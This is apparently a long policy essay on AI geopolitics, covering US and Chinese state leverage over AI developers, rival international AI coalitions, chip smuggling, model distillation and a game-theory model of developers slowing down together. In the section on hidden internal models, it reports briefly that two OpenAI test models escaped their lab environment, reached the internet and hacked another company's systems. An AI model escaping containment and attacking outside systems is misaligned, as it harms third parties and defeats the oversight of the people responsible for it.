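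Anthropic was harder for the government to replace when it offered something other developers did not. In April, White House officials discussed collaboration with Amodei on Mythos, the model that finds software flaws. Lin cites press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Emil Michael, who had called Anthropic a hostile party in March, described Mythos in May as "a separate national security moment".

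A developer's bargaining power seems to depend on how far ahead of its competitors it is. Suppose the best model is worth 10 to a government and the next best is worth 9. If the government switches from the leader to the runner-up, it loses 1. If the next best model is worth only 4, switching loses it 6, so it has a much stronger reason to compromise or to use force. The Pentagon dispute took place in a close race between several American companies, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if one of them were far ahead and refused the government's demands.

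### Three weeks without a model

Anthropic's lead also prompted the US government to restrict access to its models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected cyberdefenders and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company to keep both from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", and Anthropic disabled them for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July.

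Export controls were effective because American law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Officials could therefore use them to take a model off the market without a law on AI safety.

Anthropic complied at once and withdrew its best products, although it was suing the same government over the Pentagon's ban. It had refused to remove two restrictions from a contract worth less than 1% of its revenue. It probably responded differently this time mainly because a company can legally decline a contract but risks prosecution if it ignores an export control.

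OpenAI complied with a government request before receiving a formal order. On 26 June it confirmed that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small number of government-vetted users. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not want such vetting to become permanent but thought that cooperating would help it reach a wider release. The government had just removed a competitor's model, so its request carried more weight than it would have a month earlier.

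Observers disagree about the motive for the order against Anthropic. Brennan Center (2026) calls the episode chaotic and treats it as a possible preview of how the administration will regulate AI. Others suspect that officials used the order to continue the Pentagon's quarrel with the company. The treatment of OpenAI, which had a good relationship with the Pentagon, is some evidence against that and suggests that officials were also worried about what the models could do.

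### A framework that is voluntary on paper

All this happened within weeks of Trump signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, even though the order offers developers a "voluntary framework" for government testing and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Officials use classified benchmarks to decide which models are covered. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners. Public release usually comes after that.

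Companies had already shaped the text. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, and the White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony. It cancelled the event hours beforehand, after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other industry figures. According to Lawfare, the loudest complaint was that the review would slow American developers in the race with China, while some also feared that a voluntary system could become a licensing system. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that gave the government less time. Companies had used the race argument against regulation for years, and it still worked, but it cut the government's time by 60 days on paper and did not prevent the events of June.

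The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued from the start that the order created involuntary licensing, and it treats Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The legal basis for such a system is weak. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit requirement, because Congress has not authorised one and the order invokes no existing power to impose it. But courts can act only if somebody sues, and a developer that needs export permissions, federal contracts and the government's goodwill may prefer to wait 30 days rather than go to court.

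The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covers, who gets access, or whether developers may share models with other governments. The last question matters to allies because Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models, and Washington could restrict that testing through a document its allies have never seen.

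In public, the administration moved back towards persuasion. On 29 September six AI companies signed a one-page White House accord promising internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). At about the same time the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, began investigating several leading AI companies and could force their executives to testify.

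Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, because the government intervenes after release and without rules. Vagueness has some advantages for a government, since companies that don't know what is allowed tend to be cautious. But it also makes it harder for companies to plan products or reassure foreign customers, and harder to tell whether a decision was based on reasonable safety concerns or made out of spite.

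### Beijing's levers

China's government has more ways to influence its developers and uses them earlier, so fewer disputes reach the public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their services and pass a security assessment if those services could influence public opinion. Developers therefore negotiate with the regulator before launch. The rules also help keep out foreign competitors. When Apple wanted AI features for iPhones in China, it turned to Alibaba because American models were not approved there.

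A Chinese founder who disagrees with Beijing is unlikely to announce it as Amodei did, given what happened to Alibaba after an open clash. In October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which would have been the largest in history up to then. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. State bodies have also bought stakes of around 1%, which can come with a board seat, in some subsidiaries of technology companies.

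Chinese officials also exert control over AI developers' staff and ownership. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports and that officials were screening DeepSeek's potential investors. Moving abroad does not necessarily end this supervision. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, had moved to Singapore before it agreed to sell itself to Meta in December 2025, but the Chinese commerce ministry still announced a review of the sale the following month.

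The clearest conflict of interest is over chips. Chinese developers want the best ones, which are Nvidia's, while Beijing also wants customers for Huawei. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The attempt failed, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training, and the model was late. A month later, the newspaper reported that the internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. These reports rest on unnamed sources, but they describe Beijing pushing its developers towards worse hardware to help another Chinese company, which Washington has not done to its own frontier developers.

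The interests of Chinese AI companies and their government also diverge in other ways. Alibaba's plan to build superintelligence goes beyond what Chan thinks policymakers want from AI. Moonshot gains foreign users by giving its models away, which suits Beijing only as long as it is willing to share them. Companies that want foreign capital, staff and customers also have reason to look independent of the government, which can inspect their employees' passports.

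The record supports Segal's view that the party is in charge when it wants to stop a company from doing something. DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips suggests that Beijing may not be able to make a company succeed at something. There is also more public evidence from the United States, where a lawsuit put three months of private emails into a public court file. China has no comparable record, so a lack of visible disputes there may mean that companies agree with the party, or that they lose the argument in private.

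### What each lever costs

| Lever | United States | China | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or delay a release | Used on Fable 5 and Mythos 5; OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 under pressure | Routine, through registration before launch | Slower products and less reliable supply for customers |
| Refuse to buy | Used by the Pentagon on Claude | Available | Loss of a good model and the expense of replacing it |
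| Punish the wider business | Boycott tried, then blocked in court | Used on Alibaba and Ant | Frightened investors and founders |
| Steer inputs and staff | Not a feature of the 2026 clashes | Reportedly used on chips and travel | Delayed models and harder recruitment |
| Compel work | Threatened under the Defense Production Act | A 2017 law requires help with intelligence work | Largely unknown |

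Washington's victories had several drawbacks. The Pentagon gave up a model that it was still using to support operations in Iran after talks with Anthropic collapsed. Its contractors had to remove Claude from software they had built around it. RANE warns that restricting releases may slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell abroad, and the June order gave foreign customers a reason to consider other models. Officials presumably thought the security gain outweighed these losses, but they have published too little for anyone else to judge.

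A government that commands its developers can end up with fewer useful ones. Chinese technology shares lost more than a trillion dollars in value during the crackdown that began with Ant, though other factors contributed. In February 2025, Xi invited Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a televised meeting with business leaders, which many people took as a sign that the party needed private companies again.

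Unlike Chinese developers, American developers can win in court and make their case in public, but both protections work slowly. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while it heard the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic therefore spent over five months under the designation before the court ruled. In a race where a few months matter, a government could get its way even if it eventually lost the lawsuit.

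Most of these levers target a developer's sales. A threat to ban sales would have little effect on a developer that used its strongest AI only for its own research. Such a developer might also never reach the American testing window, which opens before a company shares a model with partners. An order worded like the one in June could still affect work inside the laboratory, because many AI researchers are foreign nationals, but only if officials knew that the model existed.

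## Do countries and companies keep to one side?

Washington can stop an American developer's sales within hours, but it has much less control over foreign governments, traders who resell American chips, and American customers who prefer a cheaper Chinese model. If the two-bloc view is right, countries would join one coalition and cut ties with the other, and companies would follow their governments. If the hedging view is right, countries and companies would keep dealing with whoever offers better terms. So far, nearly all governments have joined only one coalition, but few have stopped doing business with the other side. Companies have dealt with the other side more often than governments have.

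### What each coalition offers and demands

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. In its founding declaration, printed in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories say they will try to give trusted partners access to "the full stack" of AI technology. They also agree to coordinate how they enforce their rules on sensitive technology, to cooperate on investment security, and to seek data centres and networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The declaration names no such country, sets no penalties, and contains nothing about export licences, which most countries need to get advanced American chips.

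The declaration is not binding, and little money comes with it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes three planned awards of $1 million to $50 million each for a system to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) reports that critics call the initiative unfocused and centred on American interests, and find it odd that Canada and Mexico are outside it.

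The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026, is based on a treaty that Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analyses article by article. Members must pay annual contributions, on a scale that their Council had not yet set when he wrote, and give at least a year's notice before leaving. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks include training, matching suppliers with buyers, and aligning members' AI strategies and technical standards. Any state may apply, and the treaty sets no criteria for membership. In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

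On paper, the Chinese organisation binds its members more tightly than Pax Silica does, but it asks less of their foreign policy. It is also very new. The treaty needed only three ratifications to take effect, so at first two countries could form a quorum. China ratified first, and Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the treaty took effect. At the organisation's first meeting, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran also asked for affordable access to computing power and models, which it has little hope of getting from the United States.

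Both coalitions grew quickly over the summer and then slowed down:

| Date | Pax Silica signatories | WAICO signatories |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 | – |
| Late June 2026 | 24 | – |
| July 2026 | 25 | 29 on the 16th, 37 by the 31st |
| August 2026 | 25 | 38 |
| November 2026 | 26 | 38 |

The first and fourth figures for Pax Silica come from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and the last comes from The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. The European Union counts as one signatory. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members of the Chinese organisation, including late arrivals such as Vietnam, Iran and Georgia. Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports the 38th. China's foreign ministry also gave a total of 38 in November, according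 to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

Only Kazakhstan is known to belong to both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. If 25 countries had joined one group and 38 the other at random, out of about 195, roughly five would have ended up in both. The overlap is therefore smaller than chance would explain, as the two-bloc view predicts. But countries may be choosing by need rather than loyalty. Pax Silica's members mostly have chips, minerals, capital or ports to offer, while most of the Chinese organisation's members are developing countries that want training and cheap technology. The division might also not last. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, says it is considering joining the Chinese organisation, according to the Associated Press's *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026).

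A country doesn't need to join the Chinese organisation to get Chinese help. The research lab AidData counted at least 77 low- and middle-income countries where China has given grants or loans for projects that use or enable AI, Associated Press reports. Nigeria, Ghana and Bangladesh are among the main recipients, and none of the three is on SESEC's list of members.

Washington has since formed a smaller group inside Pax Silica. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries promised to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure together, and proposed five working groups. Kazakhstan, the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands did not sign, so the smaller group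 does not include ASML's home country. The four may not have been asked, since the State Department held the signing at a retreat for "founders".

Even members of the inner group kept talking to China. The Standard reports that within days of signing, Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of working with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing.

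### The letter on choosing sides

When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said the initiative wasn't meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Eight months later, it was drafting an ultimatum to the 35 countries that had signed a broader American statement on AI opportunity in June. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a line from the draft letter, which Reuters obtained: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Under the draft, members would get access to shared investment opportunities, and countries that also joined the Chinese initiative would be shut out.

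It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. Lider's *SAD traži od saveznika da odaberu stranu u AI utrci* reports that Reuters could not find out when the letter would go out or whether its wording would change. In October the department publicly made much the same demand, saying that countries engaging with a competing vision could not be trusted partners. But Kazakhstan was still in both groups that month, and The Standard still described it as straddling them after the November summit in Shenzhen.

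Kazakhstan's choice suggests that it doubts the threat. Its largest American-backed AI project, a planned $10 billion data centre complex, needs Nvidia chips and therefore American goodwill. Suppose that losing the project would cost Kazakhstan the full $10 billion, and that its seat in the Chinese organisation is worth $500 million, mostly in goodwill from Beijing. Kazakhstan should then stay in both only if it thinks the chance of losing the project is below 5%. The seat itself has probably brought much less than $500 million so far, so Kazakhstan must either consider punishment very unlikely or value its relationship with China at far more than $500 million.

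Kazakhstan has some reason to doubt Washington's threat to expel it. Expulsion would push a country rich in critical minerals towards China and put an American company's project at risk. It would also punish the country for joining an organisation that has barely started work.

The chip rule of November 2026 is better evidence of how Washington treats its partners. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that the Commerce Department released it on the day of the San Francisco signing. The rule singles out five countries for licences. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia belong to the Chinese organisation, Thailand was on neither list, and Singapore had just signed the American declaration. American officials seem to have chosen these countries because they thought chips might leak from there to China, regardless of which coalition each country had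 joined. If joining Pax Silica doesn't make chips easier to get, countries have little reason to give up anything to join.

### How the swing states chose

Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that "swing countries" gain power because Beijing needs to court them, while Washington already has a network of allies. But these countries have acted quite differently from each other, and for different reasons.

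**Kazakhstan** is mainly following a national plan. About half of its export income comes from oil, and its government wants AI to improve the state and become a new export industry. It cannot supply the technology itself. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The country's two main Kazakh-language models build on weights that Meta published. Its planned computing complex would hold 100,000 GPUs, and the AI minister hopes to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027.

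These strong reasons to join the American side do not give Kazakhstan a reason to avoid the Chinese one. Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025, according to local officials. President Tokayev also wants a say in the rules for AI. He told the Shanghai conference, where he spoke second, ahead of the UN secretary-general, that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. Pax Silica offers technology and industrial partnerships, but it is not a forum where Kazakhstan would help write global standards.

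**Indonesia** joined only the Chinese organisation but wants to deal with both sides. "We should be able to be part of both," said Mari Pangestu, a senior economic official, who wants the country to choose the best system. Commercial ties best explain its position, since both superpowers need its nickel and copper and it has no pressing security reason to refuse either.

**India** joined Pax Silica in February 2026, during its own AI summit. It had good reason to want a formal place on the American side because the Biden administration's short-lived rules on access to compute had left it out of the group of most trusted countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as a complete reversal of that approach. The United States also wanted India to join, partly because American officials worried about how much Chinese technology India used.

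India joined Pax Silica because it wanted American technology, but that doesn't explain why it stayed out of the Chinese organisation, since joining both would have kept more options open. JNS's *Does China’s world AI coalition change the global order?* points out that nearly every other large economy in BRICS, a group of emerging powers, joined the Chinese one. Security is the most likely reason India did not. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on the two countries' disputed border in 2020, and India has little wish to strengthen an organisation based in Shanghai.

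**The Gulf states** have split. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar signed both American declarations, and Oman joined the Chinese organisation. Saudi Arabia is not among the named members of either group. Its AI company Humain has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips, and in September it unveiled a platform built on a Chinese open model. This combination of American chips and a Chinese model matches the layer argument's prediction.

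Security explains more of the Emirati position. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* includes a headline that the United States relaxed its chip curbs for the Emirates after they supported it in the conflict with Iran. In June Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, praised the country's courage during "this incredibly trying time", according to The National (2026). The Emirates' military support seems to have brought them a benefit that Singapore did not get by signing the AI declaration.

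China can also put economic pressure on countries that side with the United States, even though its AI organisation is open to all. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's existence. China tightened its licensing of rare earth exports the next month, and in January it banned exports to Japan of rare earths with military uses, according to JNS. Beijing was punishing the statement about Taiwan, not Japan's membership of Pax Silica, but Japan's manufacturers still had to find other supplies. Japan has stayed close to Washington, but Takahiro Tsuchiya, a Kyoto professor, told Associated Press that Japan will not rule out cheaper Chinese models for less sensitive uses.

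### An earlier forced choice

The United States made G42, the leading AI firm in the United Arab Emirates, choose a side before either coalition existed. In 2023 G42 was using Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese technology companies. American officials and members of Congress feared that it might pass American technology to China. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. It also sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances in a binding agreement.

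The demand on G42 was specific. An inspector can check whether a company has removed Huawei servers or sold its shares, but it is much harder to judge whether a country is "substantively engaging" with a competing vision. The reward was also large and certain. G42 got capital and a partner with access to Nvidia's best chips, and no Chinese company could have offered the same. G42 chose mainly for commercial reasons, though American security concerns had set the terms. The 2026 draft letter made a vague demand and offered access to investments that nobody had yet specified.

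G42's choice did not bind the rest of the United Arab Emirates. Nearly two years later, the Carnegie Endowment still described the country as engaging with China to develop its AI. The United States had separated one company from Chinese hardware, and forcing a choice may not achieve more than that while China has something useful to sell.

### Chips that reach the other side

A government's partners will notice if it changes sides, because its membership of a coalition is public, whereas a trader who diverts a shipment of chips hopes to go unnoticed. Suppose a reseller can earn $20 million on such a shipment and expects to lose $200 million if caught. The deal is profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 10%. Smuggling can therefore continue in a country whose government sincerely supports the export controls.

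American prosecutors have pursued several large cases. In the best known, they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. He has pleaded not guilty, and Nvidia says it has strict compliance procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation* reports an allegation that a Shanghai company, Litong, helped move about $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips into China, perhaps 240,000 of them. If each was about as powerful as an H100, they would make up more than a third of Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, a few large networks could account for most of the smuggling.

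The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and Nvidia customer, shows how hard it can be to separate business from security. American investigators are looking into whether it diverted chips to China, and Malaysia is examining imports by its Malaysian subsidiary.

China and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing, and prosecutors had charged nobody by 12 November, according to The Indian Express' *What's next for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, and who could replace him?*. Megaspeed said executive Alice Huang had left in 2025, and it hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). Nvidia called its dealings with her routine. Its board said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets or national security, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang said Nvidia could 'be of great service' to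 China*.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. Global Rift's *The Man Nvidia Couldn't Let Go* (2026) reports that American officials have since told Congress they have no evidence that Beijing directed the affair, while the smuggling investigation remains open. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that China recruited people inside the American supply chain. If the chips did go to China, profit would be enough to explain it.

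Nvidia itself wants to sell to China openly. In October Huang told Fortune that its opportunity there was "large and growing", and that his company could win business for the United States while supplying computing power that China needs. The US government has sometimes allowed this. It stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, in April 2025, but allowed them again in July in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it approved the stronger H200 for selected customers in return for 25%. A shipment that counted as smuggling one month could therefore be a licensed sale the next. Foreign traders are harder to persuade that such sales are a betrayal when the US government is earning money from them.

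Beijing, by contrast, has discouraged large companies from buying Nvidia's chips, and Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. But many Chinese organisations still want the chips and, like American sellers, are putting their own needs ahead of their government's plan. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents and found projects that depend on restricted Nvidia processors and are worth over $3 billion, including buildings and power, according to VOA's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. In October 2026 a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought two H200s for about $123,000, although it is on an American export blacklist.

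Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries. Much of this was legal before the November rule, and American lawmakers call it a loophole. Data centre owners in Southeast Asia who rented to Chinese developers usually just wanted paying customers for their servers. A White House official made a more serious charge against Moonshot AI after its Kimi K3 model came close to the best American ones, accusing the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government disputes this, and Moonshot had not responded when The Straits Times reported the charge in October.

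Whatever the truth about Moonshot, rented computing is a weak point for any bloc because a rival can use chips without moving them across a border. The host country can still truthfully report that all its chips are in place. Officials can't enforce the new rule without knowing who the customers are, and data centre owners lose money if they check too carefully.

### Copied models

The US government has accused about half a dozen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba's AI unit, of using distillation to copy American models on an "industrial scale". China's government says the accusations are unfounded. If they are true, the companies took something from a rival, but they did not defect, because they had never joined the American side. The defectors would be any customers or resellers who helped them get around an American developer's terms of use.

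Distillation is also a normal technique that developers often use on their own models. The complaint is about distilling a model without permission, which is hard to prove from the outside. Two models may give similar answers because one was trained on the other's answers, or because both were trained on the same public text. The Straits Times notes that the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as improper copying and how to gather evidence of it.

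Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to distil even without any rivalry between states, because copying a capability costs much less than discovering it. American chip controls strengthen that reason by making computing power scarcer in China, which makes shortcuts more valuable. The controls were meant to hold China back, but they have probably encouraged distillation, one of the practices that Washington most objects to.

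### American customers for Chinese models

Many American companies use Chinese models openly. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between different companies' models. Before February 2026, Chinese models handled about 11% of the text that US firms processed through it. The weekly share later rose above 30% and peaked at 46%. The leading Chinese models cost about 60% to 90% less than the best American ones.

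The withdrawal of Anthropic's strongest models in June gave customers another reason to switch. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during the suspension and expected to save millions of dollars. But the OpenRouter figures start well before June, so they cannot show how much of the rise the withdrawal caused. Developers on OpenRouter can also switch models unusually easily and may care more about price than a bank or a hospital would, so the share across the whole American market is probably lower.

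Using a Chinese model sometimes helps China only a little. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on American servers pays the Chinese developer nothing, but it helps make the model a standard that other software is built around. It also takes revenue from American developers, who would have spent some of it on computing power. A company that sends its requests to a Chinese developer's own service also pays that developer and may expose its data.

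American companies disagreed about whether the government should intervene. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a trade group, sent the White House a letter in which 179 start-ups asked it to preserve access to Chinese open-weight models. Two days later Jensen Huang shared an open letter, signed by Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity, that defended open-weight AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted tighter restrictions because he thought Chinese models might give China military superiority or help people carry out biological and cyber attacks.

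Each company's position fits its business. The start-ups want cheap models, and Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers to free ones. Amodei's warning may still be right, and he was worried about China long before Chinese models were serious competitors. But these commercial interests make it hard for Washington to get neutral advice from the industry, and because they conflict, the companies have no single view for the government to follow or resist.

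If Washington took Amodei's side and, for example, barred Chinese models from federal contract work, American companies would face a choice like the one the State Department's draft letter presented to foreign governments. A contractor would probably give up a Chinese model to keep its federal business, much as G42 gave up Huawei. A start-up with no federal customers wouldn't have that reason to switch, but it might do so if an American open model became as good and as cheap.

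## Will rivals in fact slow down together?

Companies that won't give up a cheap Chinese model for their country's sake might still slow down out of self-interest if they thought their AI was about to cause a disaster. In 2026 the heads of several leading developers came out in favour of pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. That same year, the United States and China agreed to resume official talks on AI. But so far neither the companies nor the governments have agreed to limit how fast AI advances.

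In most models behind the trust dilemma, rivals choose once or in fixed rounds, but real developers can speed up or slow down at any time and react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two such companies would slow down without a government forcing them to.

### When slowing down pays

Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a full pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A company that races for a year gains one unit of capability. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. There is no danger while the more capable of the two companies' AIs is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the AI gets further above the threshold.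 A pause does not end the danger immediately, because AI that is already above the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies care only about profit. A company's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. A disaster permanently ends the profits of both. Fudenberg and Koh leave out the harm to everyone else, and point out that companies that cared about that harm would find pacing easier.

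Suppose *g* is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.1. If both companies race, their profits grow by 0.3 − 0.1, or 20% a year. If both move at the speed of safety, profits grow by 10% a year without any risk. Let λ be the yearly risk of disaster above the threshold, taken as constant for now, and let *r* be the rate at which the companies discount future profits. For two companies that start level with each other and with the threshold, the value of all future profits, as a multiple of today's yearly profit, is:

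pacing together: 1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)]

racing together: 1 / [*r* + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels out, which leaves:

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% a year. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, and a 10% yearly risk of losing everything cancels that out. This threshold is high, since it amounts to a 63% chance of disaster within ten years. If the risk is lower, permanent joint pacing is not stable, because either company can do better by racing, whatever the other does.

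If the risk is above 10%, both companies are better off if they both pace, but they may still race. Suppose one company is slightly ahead and its rival races regardless. If the leader slows to the safe speed, it gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 15 points of growth, and its rival's progress keeps cutting into its profits. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is above 15%, and the safe period still ends when the rival catches up and crosses the threshold. If the rival slows down too, the leader regains 5 of those points, so joint pacing is worthwhile once the risk is above 10%.

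| Yearly risk above the threshold | In the example | What can be stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 10% | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 10% to 15% | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 15% | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

When the risk grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would give racing the same value as the growing risk does. The cutoffs do not change.

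In the middle row, where the risk is 12% and the discount rate is 30%, pacing is worth 5 times today's yearly profit and racing about 4.5 times. Fear alone may not produce restraint here, because both companies can know that pacing is worth more and still race if each expects the other to. They could also sustain pacing if each threatened to race forever once the other stopped pacing. The threat is credible because, at this level of risk, racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

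Greater hostility lowers only the lower cutoff. If β rises from 0.1 to 0.25, so that each company suffers more from the other's progress, the lower cutoff falls from 10% to 2.5% while the upper one stays at 15%. More hostile rivals therefore gain more from slowing down together, but they have just as much reason to race if they can't agree. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because the safe speed is then closer to full speed. With *g* at 0.8, they would be 4% and 6%.

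Real AI companies grow much faster than the ones in this example, which makes restraint harder. If α and β were five times as large, the cutoffs would be 50% and 75% a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May 2026. The model assumes that growth continues forever, which no company could manage at that rate, but a company growing that fast would still have to see a very large risk before slowing down made commercial sense.

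Companies can also race for so long that pausing is no longer in their interest. With a 12% risk and a 30% discount rate, two companies that race for more than about five and a half months past the threshold would rather continue than pause until safety catches up, because the danger would persist during the pause while their profits stopped growing. At a 20% risk, this limit rises to just over a year and a half. If companies agree to pause only after the danger is proven, they might therefore no longer have a reason to keep the agreement.

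### Models that rivals can't see

The analysis so far assumes that each company can see exactly what the other is building. In practice, developers use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay of length *L* between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A company that breaks a pacing agreement can then build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival can start racing in response, but the cheater keeps its lead and earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

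With the same numbers as before, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough:

| Yearly risk | Longest delay at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 10.5% | About 6 months |
| 11% | About 13 months |
| 12% | About 29 months |
| 15% or more | Any |

A few months of secrecy would matter here only if the risk were barely high enough to justify pacing. But the formula is too optimistic in assuming that a hidden AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that two OpenAI test models escaped their lab environment, reached the internet and hacked another company's systems. A hidden model could also do AI research, which would let a cheater build its lead faster than the formula assumes.

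Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside each company, so that rivals learn about internal progress before deployment. This is more promising than it would seem from an older model, in which rivals take greater risks when they know each other's capabilities. That model treated the race as a single contest, so a close rival was only a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies keep adjusting, and each needs to see a breach in time to respond.

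The two economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The basic logic probably does, but in their model neither side can win the race outright. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage could hope to win before its rival responded, so the rival's threat to race in response would not deter it. It would also be much less willing than a company to let outsiders watch its most advanced work.

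### What the developers did

Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, a decision the Center for AI Safety cited in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In June, Anthropic had said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). It argued that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A company in the middle row of the table would take this position, but so might one that had no intention of pausing and thought such an agreement impossible.

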